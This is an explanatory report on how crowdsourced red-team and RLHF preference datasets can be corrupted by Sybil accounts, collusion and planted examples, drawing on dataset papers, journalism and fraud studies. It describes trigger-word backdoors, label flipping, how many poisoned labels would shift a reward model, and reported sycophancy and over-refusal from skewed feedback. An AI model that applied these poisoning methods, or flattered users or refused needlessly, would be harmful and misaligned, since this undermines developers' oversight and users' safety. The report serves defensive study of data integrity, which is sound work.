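# Sybil attacks and collusion in crowdsourced adversarial safety datasets

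## How contributor pools produce safety data and how they can be gamed

AI developers rely on large numbers of people to teach chatbots which requests to refuse and to find out where that teaching has failed. Some write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, which is called red teaming. Others compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The people or accounts that may submit data make up the contributor pool. A pool can be a few hundred paid workers or a chatbot's whole user base, and the developer usually sees accounts rather than people.

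One person can run many accounts, several people can coordinate their answers, and any contributor can submit examples meant to change the trained model. Researchers have repeatedly measured cheating for pay on crowd-work platforms, but so far they have found contributors deliberately sabotaging training data almost entirely in laboratory experiments.

### From a provoking prompt to a trained chatbot

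*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected this kind of data. Its red team consisted of 324 crowd workers in the United States, who held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". Suppose a worker poses as a locksmith's apprentice and asks how to open a neighbour's front door. The screen shows two answers, A, which names the tools and the order in which to use them, and B, which declines and suggests phoning the neighbour. The worker marks A as more harmful, writes a follow-up and sees two more answers. After about four such turns, the worker rates how successful the attack was on a scale from 0 to 4.

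Each time a worker picks one of two answers to a prompt, the developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice as preference data. In the red-team task, workers pick the worse answer, so the developer records the other one as preferred. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected 42,000 red-team comparisons this way in their core dataset, alongside 44,000 comparisons in which workers chose the more helpful answer.

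The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's share to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models against this curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data matched people's choices very closely, and models trained on a mix of helpfulness and red-team data were slightly under-confident.

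The developer fits the scores by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), averaged over all the pairs regardless of who labelled them. A label that agrees with the current scores barely moves them, while one that contradicts them moves them much more. When answer a leads answer b by two points, a label for b pushes on the gap about seven times as hard as another label for a.

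In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call the whole method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Users never see the locksmith conversation, but it has shifted the scores of every answer that resembles A or B. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the pairs. Bad data can also corrupt models trained this way. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) corrupted image generators both with and without a separate reward model.

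### Who contributes, and for what reward

Most of Anthropic's red team in 2022 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Ganguli and colleagues paid these workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They also hired 17 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, at $20 an hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations from people on hourly pay, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that paying per example gives evaluators a reason to cut corners.

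Many developers now reach labellers through annotation companies and data platforms. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the typical rater as working in a managed production system, often as a crowd worker or contractor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 confirms that workers from such platforms still select preferred answers, evaluate safety and test models adversarially. Contractors have wages and future assignments to lose, which gives them some reason not to cheat, but developers know these workers mainly through the intermediary.

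Volunteers have other reasons to take part. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, gathered chatbot training conversations from the public. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports a survey answered by 270 contributors, whose stated motives varied widely. About 40% were contributing to an open-source project for the first time, and more than 95% were glad to have taken part. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it mostly reached active and presumably satisfied members. Unpaid contributors have no financial reason to fake work, but a project that anyone can join also admits people who want to push an opinion.

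Competition entrants work for prizes and standing. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack AI models, with backing from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. One contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a separate contest in which the top seven places earned between $250 and $8,000. Each challenge also offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt, and a rival could take that money by submitting a shorter one. Such contests have become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between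 late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a three-week bounty with large prizes.

Ordinary users are the largest pool. OpenAI says its sources of human feedback include employees, AI trainers, red teamers, and users whose settings allow it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that chats may enter training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise gives permission. These users aren't paid for their feedback and give it because they want a better answer or want to complain about a bad one.

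Their clicks can still change a model that millions of people use. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified this behaviour because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Other changes in the update may also have contributed, but no attacker was involved.

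### Sybil attacks, collusion and planted examples

In a Sybil attack, one person or group controls many identities that the system counts as separate people. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur analysed the problem in computer networks that guard against faulty members by asking several of them the same question. This safeguard fails if one party controls the members being asked. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks remain possible under all realistic conditions. In collusion, the contributors are real and separate people, but they coordinate answers that the system assumes are independent.

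"Sybil attack" and "collusion" describe who controls the accounts, whereas data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The simplest form for preference data is the label flip, which marks the worse answer as the preferred one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. Contributors to a live pool often have more freedom because they also write the prompts, so they can attempt a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

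A hypothetical example shows how the abuses differ. A developer runs a pool of 20 accounts. Any account may write prompts, three randomly chosen accounts label each pair of answers, and the majority label enters the dataset.

- Marta owns six of the accounts. Whenever the draw picks two or three of them for the same pair, she does the work once, copies the answer and collects a payment for each account. This is a Sybil attack. Of the 1,140 possible trios of labellers, 230 contain at least two of her accounts, so she alone settles the label on about one pair in five.
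- Now give the six accounts to six real people who swap answers in a group chat. They settle the same fifth of the labels by collusion. An identity check that would expose Marta finds nothing wrong with them.
- Tom has one account and no accomplices. He writes prompts about a diet pill that he sells, and marks any answer that warns against it as the more harmful. He is planting examples, but the other two labellers will usually outvote him.

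These abuses are easy to combine. Marta could write Tom's prompts from one account and vote for his labels from the rest, and any check that rewards agreement would rate her accounts as reliable. Tom could also act alone in a pool with a weaker design. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that in Anthropic's public dataset, a single worker both chose the prompt and ranked the two answers, so there was no majority to overcome.

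### Pay, promotion and sabotage

Marta wants more money for less work, which is the usual motive and the one that crowd-work platforms' payment schemes directly encourage. Her labels may be random, copied or produced by a chatbot. She does not care what the model learns, and any damage to it is a by-product.

Tom wants the model to speak well of something, such as a product, a politician or a cause. He has to steer the labels in one direction, but only on that narrow subject, and he can work honestly on everything else. There is evidence that this method can work. Duan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which planted preference pairs changed a language model's sentiment towards chosen entities.

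Rando and Tramèr imagine a saboteur who joins the annotator pool to install a hidden way around the model's safety training, while keeping the model's behavior normal the rest of the time. They consider it reasonable to assume that an adversary could control some of the data, because developers need so much of it and it is hard to check. Duan and colleagues also assume that an attacker has access to the annotation workforce, and they say they could not verify this.

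Under the Bradley-Terry formula, saboteurs do more damage than random clickers who supply the same share of labels. If 90% of honest labels on a common type of request favour the safe answer, the fitted gap between the safe and harmful answers is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If random clickers supply a fifth of the labels, the safe answer's share drops to 82% and the gap to 1.5. If saboteurs who always choose the harmful answer supply that fifth, the share drops to 72% and the gap to 0.9. The safe answer still scores higher in both cases, and saboteurs would need about 44% of the labels to close the gap. They are much more likely to succeed on rare subjects and secret trigger phrases, because few honest contributors label such examples and a handful of planted pairs may be the reward model's only relevant training data.

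### Why safety data are a special case

Most data cleaning assumes that bad content looks bad. OpenAI, for example, reports using safety classifiers to help keep harmful material out of GPT-5.6's training data. A filter like that would throw away a red-team dataset, because the developer has asked for threats, slurs and requests for help with crimes. A planted example looks no worse than the thousands of honest ones around it. Contributors also have wide latitude in what they write. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to be creative and kept their instructions fairly open-ended, which helps find unexpected failures but also makes an odd prompt unremarkable.

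The labels are no easier to police. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on each worker's judgment, and agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers was later only about 63%. Part of the disagreement is honest difference of opinion. The *DICES* project collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings of chatbot conversations from almost 300 people, and *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that a more diverse pool of raters disagreed much more often. This undermines gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones as a standard check on crowd workers, because the "known" answer to many safety questions is one group's opinion.

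Some honest answers hardly express an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who deletes a suspicious group of raters may therefore change what counts as harmful in the dataset, whether the group was a fraud ring or honest people who shared a view.

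Even a strong pattern in the errors proves little about intent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes, as a plausible and testable hypothesis, that raters' working conditions could push their labels in a consistent direction. A worker who moves from the helpfulness task to the red-team task and forgets that the second requires choosing the worse answer will also produce a run of reversed labels.

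### What a planted example can do

Contributors do the least conspicuous damage when they create a blind spot, either by marking dangerous answers on one subject as the safer ones or by filling the dataset with easy attacks on familiar subjects so that others never come up. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate red-team datasets, and argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that these datasets define what counts as harm and that harms nobody wrote prompts about may go unexamined. They are concerned with honest omissions, such as the experiences of migrants or young people, but a deliberate omission would work the same way and would contain no false label for an auditor to find.

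A backdoor is harder to install and worse if it succeeds. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, an annotator puts a secret word in harmful prompts and rewards obedience whenever the word appears. The chatbot should then refuse harmful requests that lack the word, so it would pass ordinary safety tests. In their experiments, the reward model was much easier to corrupt than the chatbot.

Planted labels can also make a model refuse too much. A contributor who marks useful answers to innocent questions as harmful trains the reward model to score evasive answers highly. Honest data already push models toward evasion. Bai and colleagues found that heavily emphasizing harm avoidance produces "safe" replies that do not address what the person needed, so a developer who noticed more needless refusals would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

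Red-team data are used to test models as well as train them, so a bad example can distort a safety score without changing the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark built from contest submissions. The organisers filtered the submissions with a strict AI judge, sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour, and ran the resulting 4,700 attacks against 19 models. The judge can remove attacks that never worked, but it can't recover those that entrants withheld, perhaps to win a later round. A benchmark without the withheld attacks would make every model look safer than it is. Contributors who grade their own success, as on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, can distort the result more directly. Buyers and regulators see scores of this general kind. For instance, Anthropic (2026) reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark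 from Gray Swan and two government institutes, an attacker with 15 tries had an 83.2% chance of fooling Claude Haiku 4.5 but a 7.1% chance of fooling its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed poisoning by individual evaluators among the open problems of RLHF, and gave the example of an annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a trigger phrase appears. They classed poisoning as a tractable problem, which better practice within RLHF could address, rather than a fundamental one, which would require a different method. Their reason was that developers could select evaluators more carefully and improve quality assurance. They also wrote that it was unclear how feasible such attacks were, and warned that cost pressure would push companies towards free data from their own users, some of which might be poisoned.

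## What dataset authors and investigators have found in real contributor pools

Outsiders learn about real contributor pools from dataset papers and journalism. Some dataset authors publish counts of who submitted what and comment on work that disappointed them. Their papers give precise figures on submissions but little detail about people, because the authors mostly knew their workers as accounts. Journalists have joined account-selling groups, obtained internal documents from annotation companies and interviewed contractors. Their reporting has more detail about people, but it relies on partial leaks and on sellers who have reasons to boast. Together, these sources document plenty of fraud for pay and one anonymous admission of deliberate sabotage. No one has traced a planted example from any of these cases to the behaviour of a released model.

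### A few workers supply most of the data

Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 attacks from 324 workers, about 50 of whom wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Those prolific workers averaged about 620 attacks each, and the others averaged fewer than 30. At Anthropic's Mechanical Turk rates, a worker earned between $930 and $1,180 for 620 attacks. Bai and colleagues, whose data overlap with that set, found that roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80% of the data they had collected.

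Contributions can become this concentrated without anyone cheating. Anthropic let workers take on more tasks after finishing the first, and some people had more time or liked the work better. But concentration means a bad contributor can do more damage if they are among the most active. If 324 workers had contributed equally, each would have supplied 0.3% of the attacks. Members of the group of 50 supplied an average of 1.6% each, and members of Bai and colleagues' group of 20 supplied an average of 4% each.

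A small group of contributors is also practical to vet, since a researcher can get to know 20 people. Bai and colleagues started with US-based workers who held Amazon's "master" qualification, because they had spot-checked the general and international workforce and found considerably worse data. They then read the most prolific workers' conversations, judged how sophisticated and varied these were, and kept a list of "select" workers for the rest of the project. They banned a few people for very poor work.

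The spot checks covered workers' writing but not their labels. Writing was much easier to assess, and Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of the answers. A contributor who wrote lively conversations and then marked the wrong answer would have passed. The 63% agreement between researchers and workers came from a later comparison of about 320 examples. On those examples, the researchers agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model trained on the workers' choices. Training may have averaged out some scattered individual mistakes, but averaging doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction.

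Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the prolific workers had skewed their main results. They fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline, so that a few unusually skilled or unskilled attackers could not make one AI model look safer than another. The comparisons between AI models held up. This is good evidence about which models were hard to attack, but the researchers did not test whether any worker's labels would mislead a reward model.

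Both tallies count accounts, so they would understate the concentration if one person had held three of the busiest ones. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that in two academic studies on Mechanical Turk, 33% to 56.4% of the accounts belonged to people who each controlled several. Those figures may not apply to Anthropic's workers, who had to hold long conversations and, in Bai and colleagues' project, had a researcher reading them. The demographic survey of the red team would not help find duplicates. Only 115 of the 324 workers completed it, and because the data were anonymous, the researchers could not relate people's backgrounds to their attacks.

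### Templates and gaps

Some of Anthropic's workers produced attacks quickly by reusing the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y" and changing the group and the letter each time. The instructions asked for creativity and one topic per attack, and workers had to describe their plan before each conversation, but a template nominally meets most of these requirements. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the behavior to the pay scheme, because Mechanical Turk workers earn more when they finish more tasks in an hour.

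This is cheating only in a loose sense, since each attack was a real attempt to make the model misbehave, but it still distorts the data. Reward model training weights every pair equally, so a hundred variations on one insult count a hundred times, while a subtle attack that took a worker twenty minutes counts once. The template also makes the dataset look broader than it is. Several of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed noted that many red-team prompts differ from one another by only a few words. Of the 22 interviewees, 20 thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and they judged it largely by how often attacks succeed and how much of the space they cover. A template that works has a high success rate, and counting its near-duplicates as separate prompts could make its coverage look high too.

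The same dataset has gaps that seem unintended. Anthropic had trained its models partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. In informal tests, staff got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no attacks of this kind. The researchers suspect that domain experts or a hint in the instructions might have produced the missing code attacks.

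An honest crowd of 324 people can overlook a simple and effective attack, so a gap in a dataset is not evidence that its contributors agreed to withhold attacks.

### How far raters agree on what succeeded

Workers rated the success of their own attacks, so Ganguli and colleagues checked whether other people would give the same ratings. They randomly sampled 1,000 attacks, half against a model that was only prompted to be harmless and half against a model trained with RLHF. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated the attacker's success on the same scale from 0 to 4.

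The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss's kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Among the three reviewers and the original attacker, it was 0.32. The figure is low partly because kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a plain disagreement, just like a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and everything else as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Without the attacker, it reached 0.55. They describe the agreement as poor to fair.

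These kappa values can be roughly converted into rates of agreement. Workers reported success in about 35% of their attacks. If that share held in the sample, two people rating at random would agree 54.5% of the time, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 80% of the attacks. The overall kappa would fall to 0.49 if the attacker and a typical reviewer agreed on about 74%.

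The lower figure for attackers could mean that some of them exaggerated. It could equally mean that they knew what they had been trying to get, and so recognised successes or failures that a stranger missed. Raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge some conversations. Ganguli and colleagues point out that someone with no background in chemistry can hardly tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

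Someone who deliberately misjudged one attack in ten would be hard to pick out among colleagues who honestly disagree on one in five. A fraud investigator would have to look for a pattern in the errors, such as a cluster on one subject.

Anthropic hired its reviewers through Upwork, paid them at least $20 an hour and put them in a shared Slack channel, where they could ask questions, swap examples and chat. Experts on the welfare of content moderators had recommended hourly pay and a sense of community for people who read disturbing material all day. Hourly pay also removes the reason to rush. The shared channel's effect on data quality is harder to assess, because people who discuss cases with one another develop common habits of judgment, which may explain some of their agreement. Bai and colleagues also set up a Slack channel for their select workers. Talk among raters is a normal and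 often humane part of the work, so the fact that contributors know each other is, by itself, poor evidence of collusion.

### What open projects disclose, and who reuses the data

The volunteer project OpenAssistant drew on more than 13,500 people. Its organisers warned that the most engaged contributors supplied more of the annotations, so their values and interests might be over-represented. HackAPrompt, a 2023 public competition to make language models ignore their instructions, gathered more than 600,000 prompts from about 2,800 people. The reliability of these head counts depends on the sign-up process. People have a direct reason to register twice for a contest that limits attempts or prizes per account, but little reason to do so for a volunteer project unless they want more influence over the result.

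The contributors to a public dataset can influence models that its authors never see. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited 12 practitioners who had built red-team datasets and 10 who had used existing ones without revision. The researchers also searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, but stopped after the first 100 results because the later ones contained so many copies of higher-ranked datasets. They list Anthropic's data among four major red-team datasets. Several hundred template insults from a few hurried workers in 2022 may have passed through many later projects, whose developers knew even less about the workers than Anthropic did.

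Commercial datasets are harder to examine. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners to talk, and three agreed. The researchers note that companies often do this work in confidential settings. Most of what the public knows about commercial pools has come from reporters.

### The market in verified accounts

Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, pays contractors according to customary rates in their country. An account registered in the United States or western Europe therefore earns much more than one registered in Kenya or India, and people in poorer countries will pay to use it. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a report by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers for AlgorithmWatch, describes the resulting trade. Some buyers take over an account outright. In other cases the registered owner keeps the account, finds someone abroad to do the tasks and splits the pay.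 Sellers also advertised accounts on other platforms, including Prolific and CrowdGen.

The reporters first posed as a man with a Spanish phone number. In a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members they met "Felix", who had a Kenyan number and wanted to open an Outlier account in the Spaniard's name. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. The reporters broke off the registration after a text message to the Spanish phone and a request for photo identification. They had confirmed that someone was recruiting real people's identities, but they had not seen any false account begin work, and their only source for the figure of ten a day was Felix, who was trying to obtain someone else's identity.

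Another member of the group, "Rehan", offered to sell the reporters an account for $70. After they paid, he asked for $30 more, then another $50. They refused the last demand and never received an account. Some sellers are scammers, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of accounts actually transferred.

The second experiment produced better evidence. The reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. One man in India instead offered them an Indian account for $25. The other six people they spoke to were Kenyans who wanted the job. One of them, "Victor", showed the reporters a Canadian account that he said he had used the week before, and said its owner paid him 50%. "Jonathan", from Nairobi, sent images to support his claim that he had worked on an Italian account. "Mugo" said he managed a team of workers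 and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, though he did not know why.

Mugo's figure deserves more weight than Felix's, because a man looking for business gains little by admitting that the platform keeps catching him, but the figure rests on his word alone. If it is true, Outlier's detection works at least some of the time, but nobody outside the company can tell how long those accounts had been submitting data or how many similar accounts it missed.

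It is also unclear whether Mugo's operation was a Sybil attack. If 40 people each worked on one account, Outlier had 40 separate workers whose judgments could have been independent, and it was wrong only about their names and countries. If five people shared the 40 accounts, Outlier counted each of them about eight times. A manager who hands out accounts can also hand out answers, which would turn separate workers into a colluding group. AlgorithmWatch's evidence concerns who used the accounts, so it does not show which of these happened.

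Borrowed accounts do not necessarily mean bad work. Victor thought that accounts survived when the work was good, and said that many people lost theirs by submitting rubbish. Someone who has paid for access or owes half the proceeds to a Canadian has a strong reason to keep the account in good standing. But borrowed accounts can still damage safety data in a subtler way, because judgments of harm differ between groups. A developer who wants to know what Italians find offensive but receives the opinions of a mathematician in Nairobi has bad data, even if the mathematician is careful and honest.

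Outlier did not directly answer AlgorithmWatch's question about whether the people who sign up are the people who do the tasks. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that the company also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, promptly investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people and investigating the Facebook rings. Stricter checks have also drawn objections. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier's monitoring in October 2026 and that Scale AI rejected the allegations.

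Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reported at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI-training accounts. When the reporters alerted Meta, which had invested $14 billion in Scale AI in June 2025, it removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content" and said it was still investigating. That count combines groups with individual posts, so it doesn't show how many groups were removed. The leading annotation companies told the reporters that they ban account reselling and have safeguards against it.

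Business Insider also reports, citing internal documents, that Scale AI had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years. The duplicate accounts are the most relevant detail here, because the evidence comes from the company's own files and concerns one person holding several accounts. The Facebook groups show how openly people advertise, but measuring what share of any dataset came from traded or duplicate accounts would require the platforms' own records of logins, payments and submissions.

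### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed leak about bad data concerns "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's AI systems. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. The programme was meant for people with expert knowledge, but according to Landymore's summary of the *Inc.* report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

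Former contractors described how this could happen. A queue manager, whose job was to review and approve other people's work, told *Inc.* that clients asked for contributors with particular degrees but that nobody checked whether the contributors had them. The manager said the staff who assigned contributors once sent the team 800 spammers, who then spammed every available task. Former contractors also said that many spammers got paid and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

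A banned worker who returns under a new account is using several identities one after another. A bad reputation does not deter this worker, who can replace the damaged account with a clean one. However, this tactic does not let the worker outvote honest raters on a single item, as using many accounts at the same time would.

Scale AI reportedly responded with broad measures, and some memos called for turning away or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban punishes honest people in those countries. It probably also raises the price of borrowed accounts from other countries, which the Kenyans whom AlgorithmWatch later met were looking for.

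Whether the spam ever reached Google is disputed. Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering data to customers. *Inc.*, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data. Landymore wonders whether the spam could help explain the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but he offers no evidence for a link.

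Scale AI's reply and the contractors' stories can both be true, because the contractors were describing the submissions that came in and the spokesperson was describing the data that was delivered. The contractors said there were too few people to track down the spammers, so it is doubtful that the filter caught everything, but only the delivered files could show how much got through. Internal memos also make a programme look worse than it is, since managers write them when something has gone wrong.

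In all of these cases, the spammers wanted payment for work they had not done, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone was trying to make Google's models learn a particular behavior.

### Contractors who used AI, and one who chose the worst answers

By 2026 chatbots could do much of an annotator's job convincingly, and annotation companies were firing people for using them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI's models, rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. According to one document, the workforce on these projects can exceed ten thousand people.

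Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and showed what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms is using AI.

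These accounts show that the practice exists and that companies punish it. They do not give a rate, because "tons" is imprecise and reviewers looking for AI use have to guess. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and may not use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Scale AI's supervisors on the Google programme had instead been told to run submissions through one. Reviewers who judge by style and speed will miss careful cheats and sometimes accuse honest people who write in a formulaic way. The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, so that cheats cannot learn what to hide, but this gives innocent workers little specific to respond to.

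AI use can also look like collusion. Suppose ten contractors who have never met each paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot and copy its choice. The developer receives ten matching labels and takes them for ten independent opinions. A statistical test for coordinated accounts might well flag the contractors, even though they never coordinated. Training on these labels would also pass the chatbot's preferences to the next model, when the developer was paying for human judgment.

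Cox's fourth interviewee, a contractor who had worked on training models for various AI companies, is a rare example of a saboteur outside the laboratory. Cox does not name OpenAI as one of those companies. The contractor said they sometimes chose answers at random without paying attention, and at other times deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

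The arithmetic supports that doubt if the work is evenly spread. In the earlier example, 90% of honest labels favour the safe answer and the fitted gap is 2.20 points. If one of 200 equally busy raters always chooses the harmful answer, the gap shrinks to 2.15. In a pool as concentrated as Bai and colleagues', an average member of the top 20 who did the same would shrink it to 1.85, a drop about seven times as large, though the safe answer would still win comfortably. Poisoning experiments have tested how much a smaller share of targeted labels can do.

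This contractor had no specific target, unlike someone planting a trigger phrase or promoting a product. Mixing random choices with bad ones on whatever prompts came up spreads the damage thinly and looks like ordinary careless work. The evidence is very weak, since it is one anonymous person's description of their own behaviour, with no labels that anyone could check. Still, at least one paid rater says they tried to make a model worse, and neither the dataset papers nor the reports on account sales contain such an admission.

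### Tay and coordinated users

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot in public is Microsoft's Tay, which predates RLHF chatbots. Microsoft released Tay to talk with people on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who had exploited a vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

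Tay posted some of its worst messages because users discovered that it would repeat a sentence on request, and they dictated what they wanted it to post. This required no change to the model. Tay also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated. It may have picked up some of its language from users, since Microsoft had advertised it as a bot that would get smarter through conversation. Without a technical account from Microsoft, outsiders cannot say how much of the behaviour came from learning and how much from repetition.

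Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers will coordinate to make a chatbot misbehave, but weak evidence about poisoned training data. Its users also saw the result of each attempt within seconds and could try again. In a preference dataset, a rater who marks a harmful answer as the better one may wait months for the trained model and will then struggle to detect the label's effect.

Similar groups have formed since. One practitioner in South Korea told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about an online community where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a humanlike social chatbot. Some of them tried to make it produce hate speech. The practitioner's team collected the forum's discussions and studied them as a record of manual red teaming.

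## Studies measuring fraud on crowd-work platforms

Reporters and contractors can show that a kind of cheating happens, but not how often. Academic researchers can better estimate the rate because they run their own surveys on crowd-work platforms and record internet addresses, keystrokes and completion times. Their estimates of the share of work that involves a chatbot range from 1% to more than 80%. Most of these studies concern people who answer surveys or summarise texts, so they are indirect evidence about people who attack chatbots or compare chatbots' answers.

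### Masked locations and repeat participation

In the summer of 2018, researchers using Mechanical Turk suddenly received large numbers of nonsensical answers. These came mainly from people outside the United States who hid their location behind virtual private servers, which relay a user's internet traffic, to take surveys meant for Americans. Many had suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically.

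Among nearly 25,000 respondents to earlier surveys, the share with a foreign or masked IP address peaked at about 20% in 2018. It was already above 15% in April 2015, at least three years before researchers noticed the practice.

In a survey of 576 people in August 2018, 23.9% of respondents who masked their IP addresses failed at least one quality check, compared with 2.8% of those with ordinary American addresses. Masked respondents also spent more than four times as long on questions about American politics, presumably because they were looking up the answers. But a masked address is weak evidence against any one person, since some Americans hide theirs for privacy and about three quarters of the masked respondents passed every check.

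Repeat participation is harder to count. In another Mechanical Turk survey that month, about 5% of 2,000 responses came from an internet address that appeared more than once. This figure could be too high because housemates can share an address, or too low because one person can use a different address for each account. If the far higher estimates in *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* are typical, matching addresses misses most duplicate accounts.

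By July 2020, after Amazon tightened its rules, the share of responses from foreign, duplicate or blacklisted IP addresses had fallen from about 20% to about 10%. In *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2019) had warned that fraudulent workers would probably keep finding ways around IP address screening.

Insincere answers became more common over the same period. The surveys asked about rare traits, such as having an artificial limb or belonging to a gang, and the share of people claiming at least two rose from 6% in 2018 to 21% in 2020. Some of these people may have clicked "yes" without reading. But more than 14% of the 2020 participants also admitted to giving inaccurate, humorous answers in surveys. People who do this resemble saboteurs more than ordinary cheats do, because they answer falsely on purpose and earn nothing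 extra by it. However, joking about gang membership is very different from trying to change what a model learns.

### Workers who use chatbots

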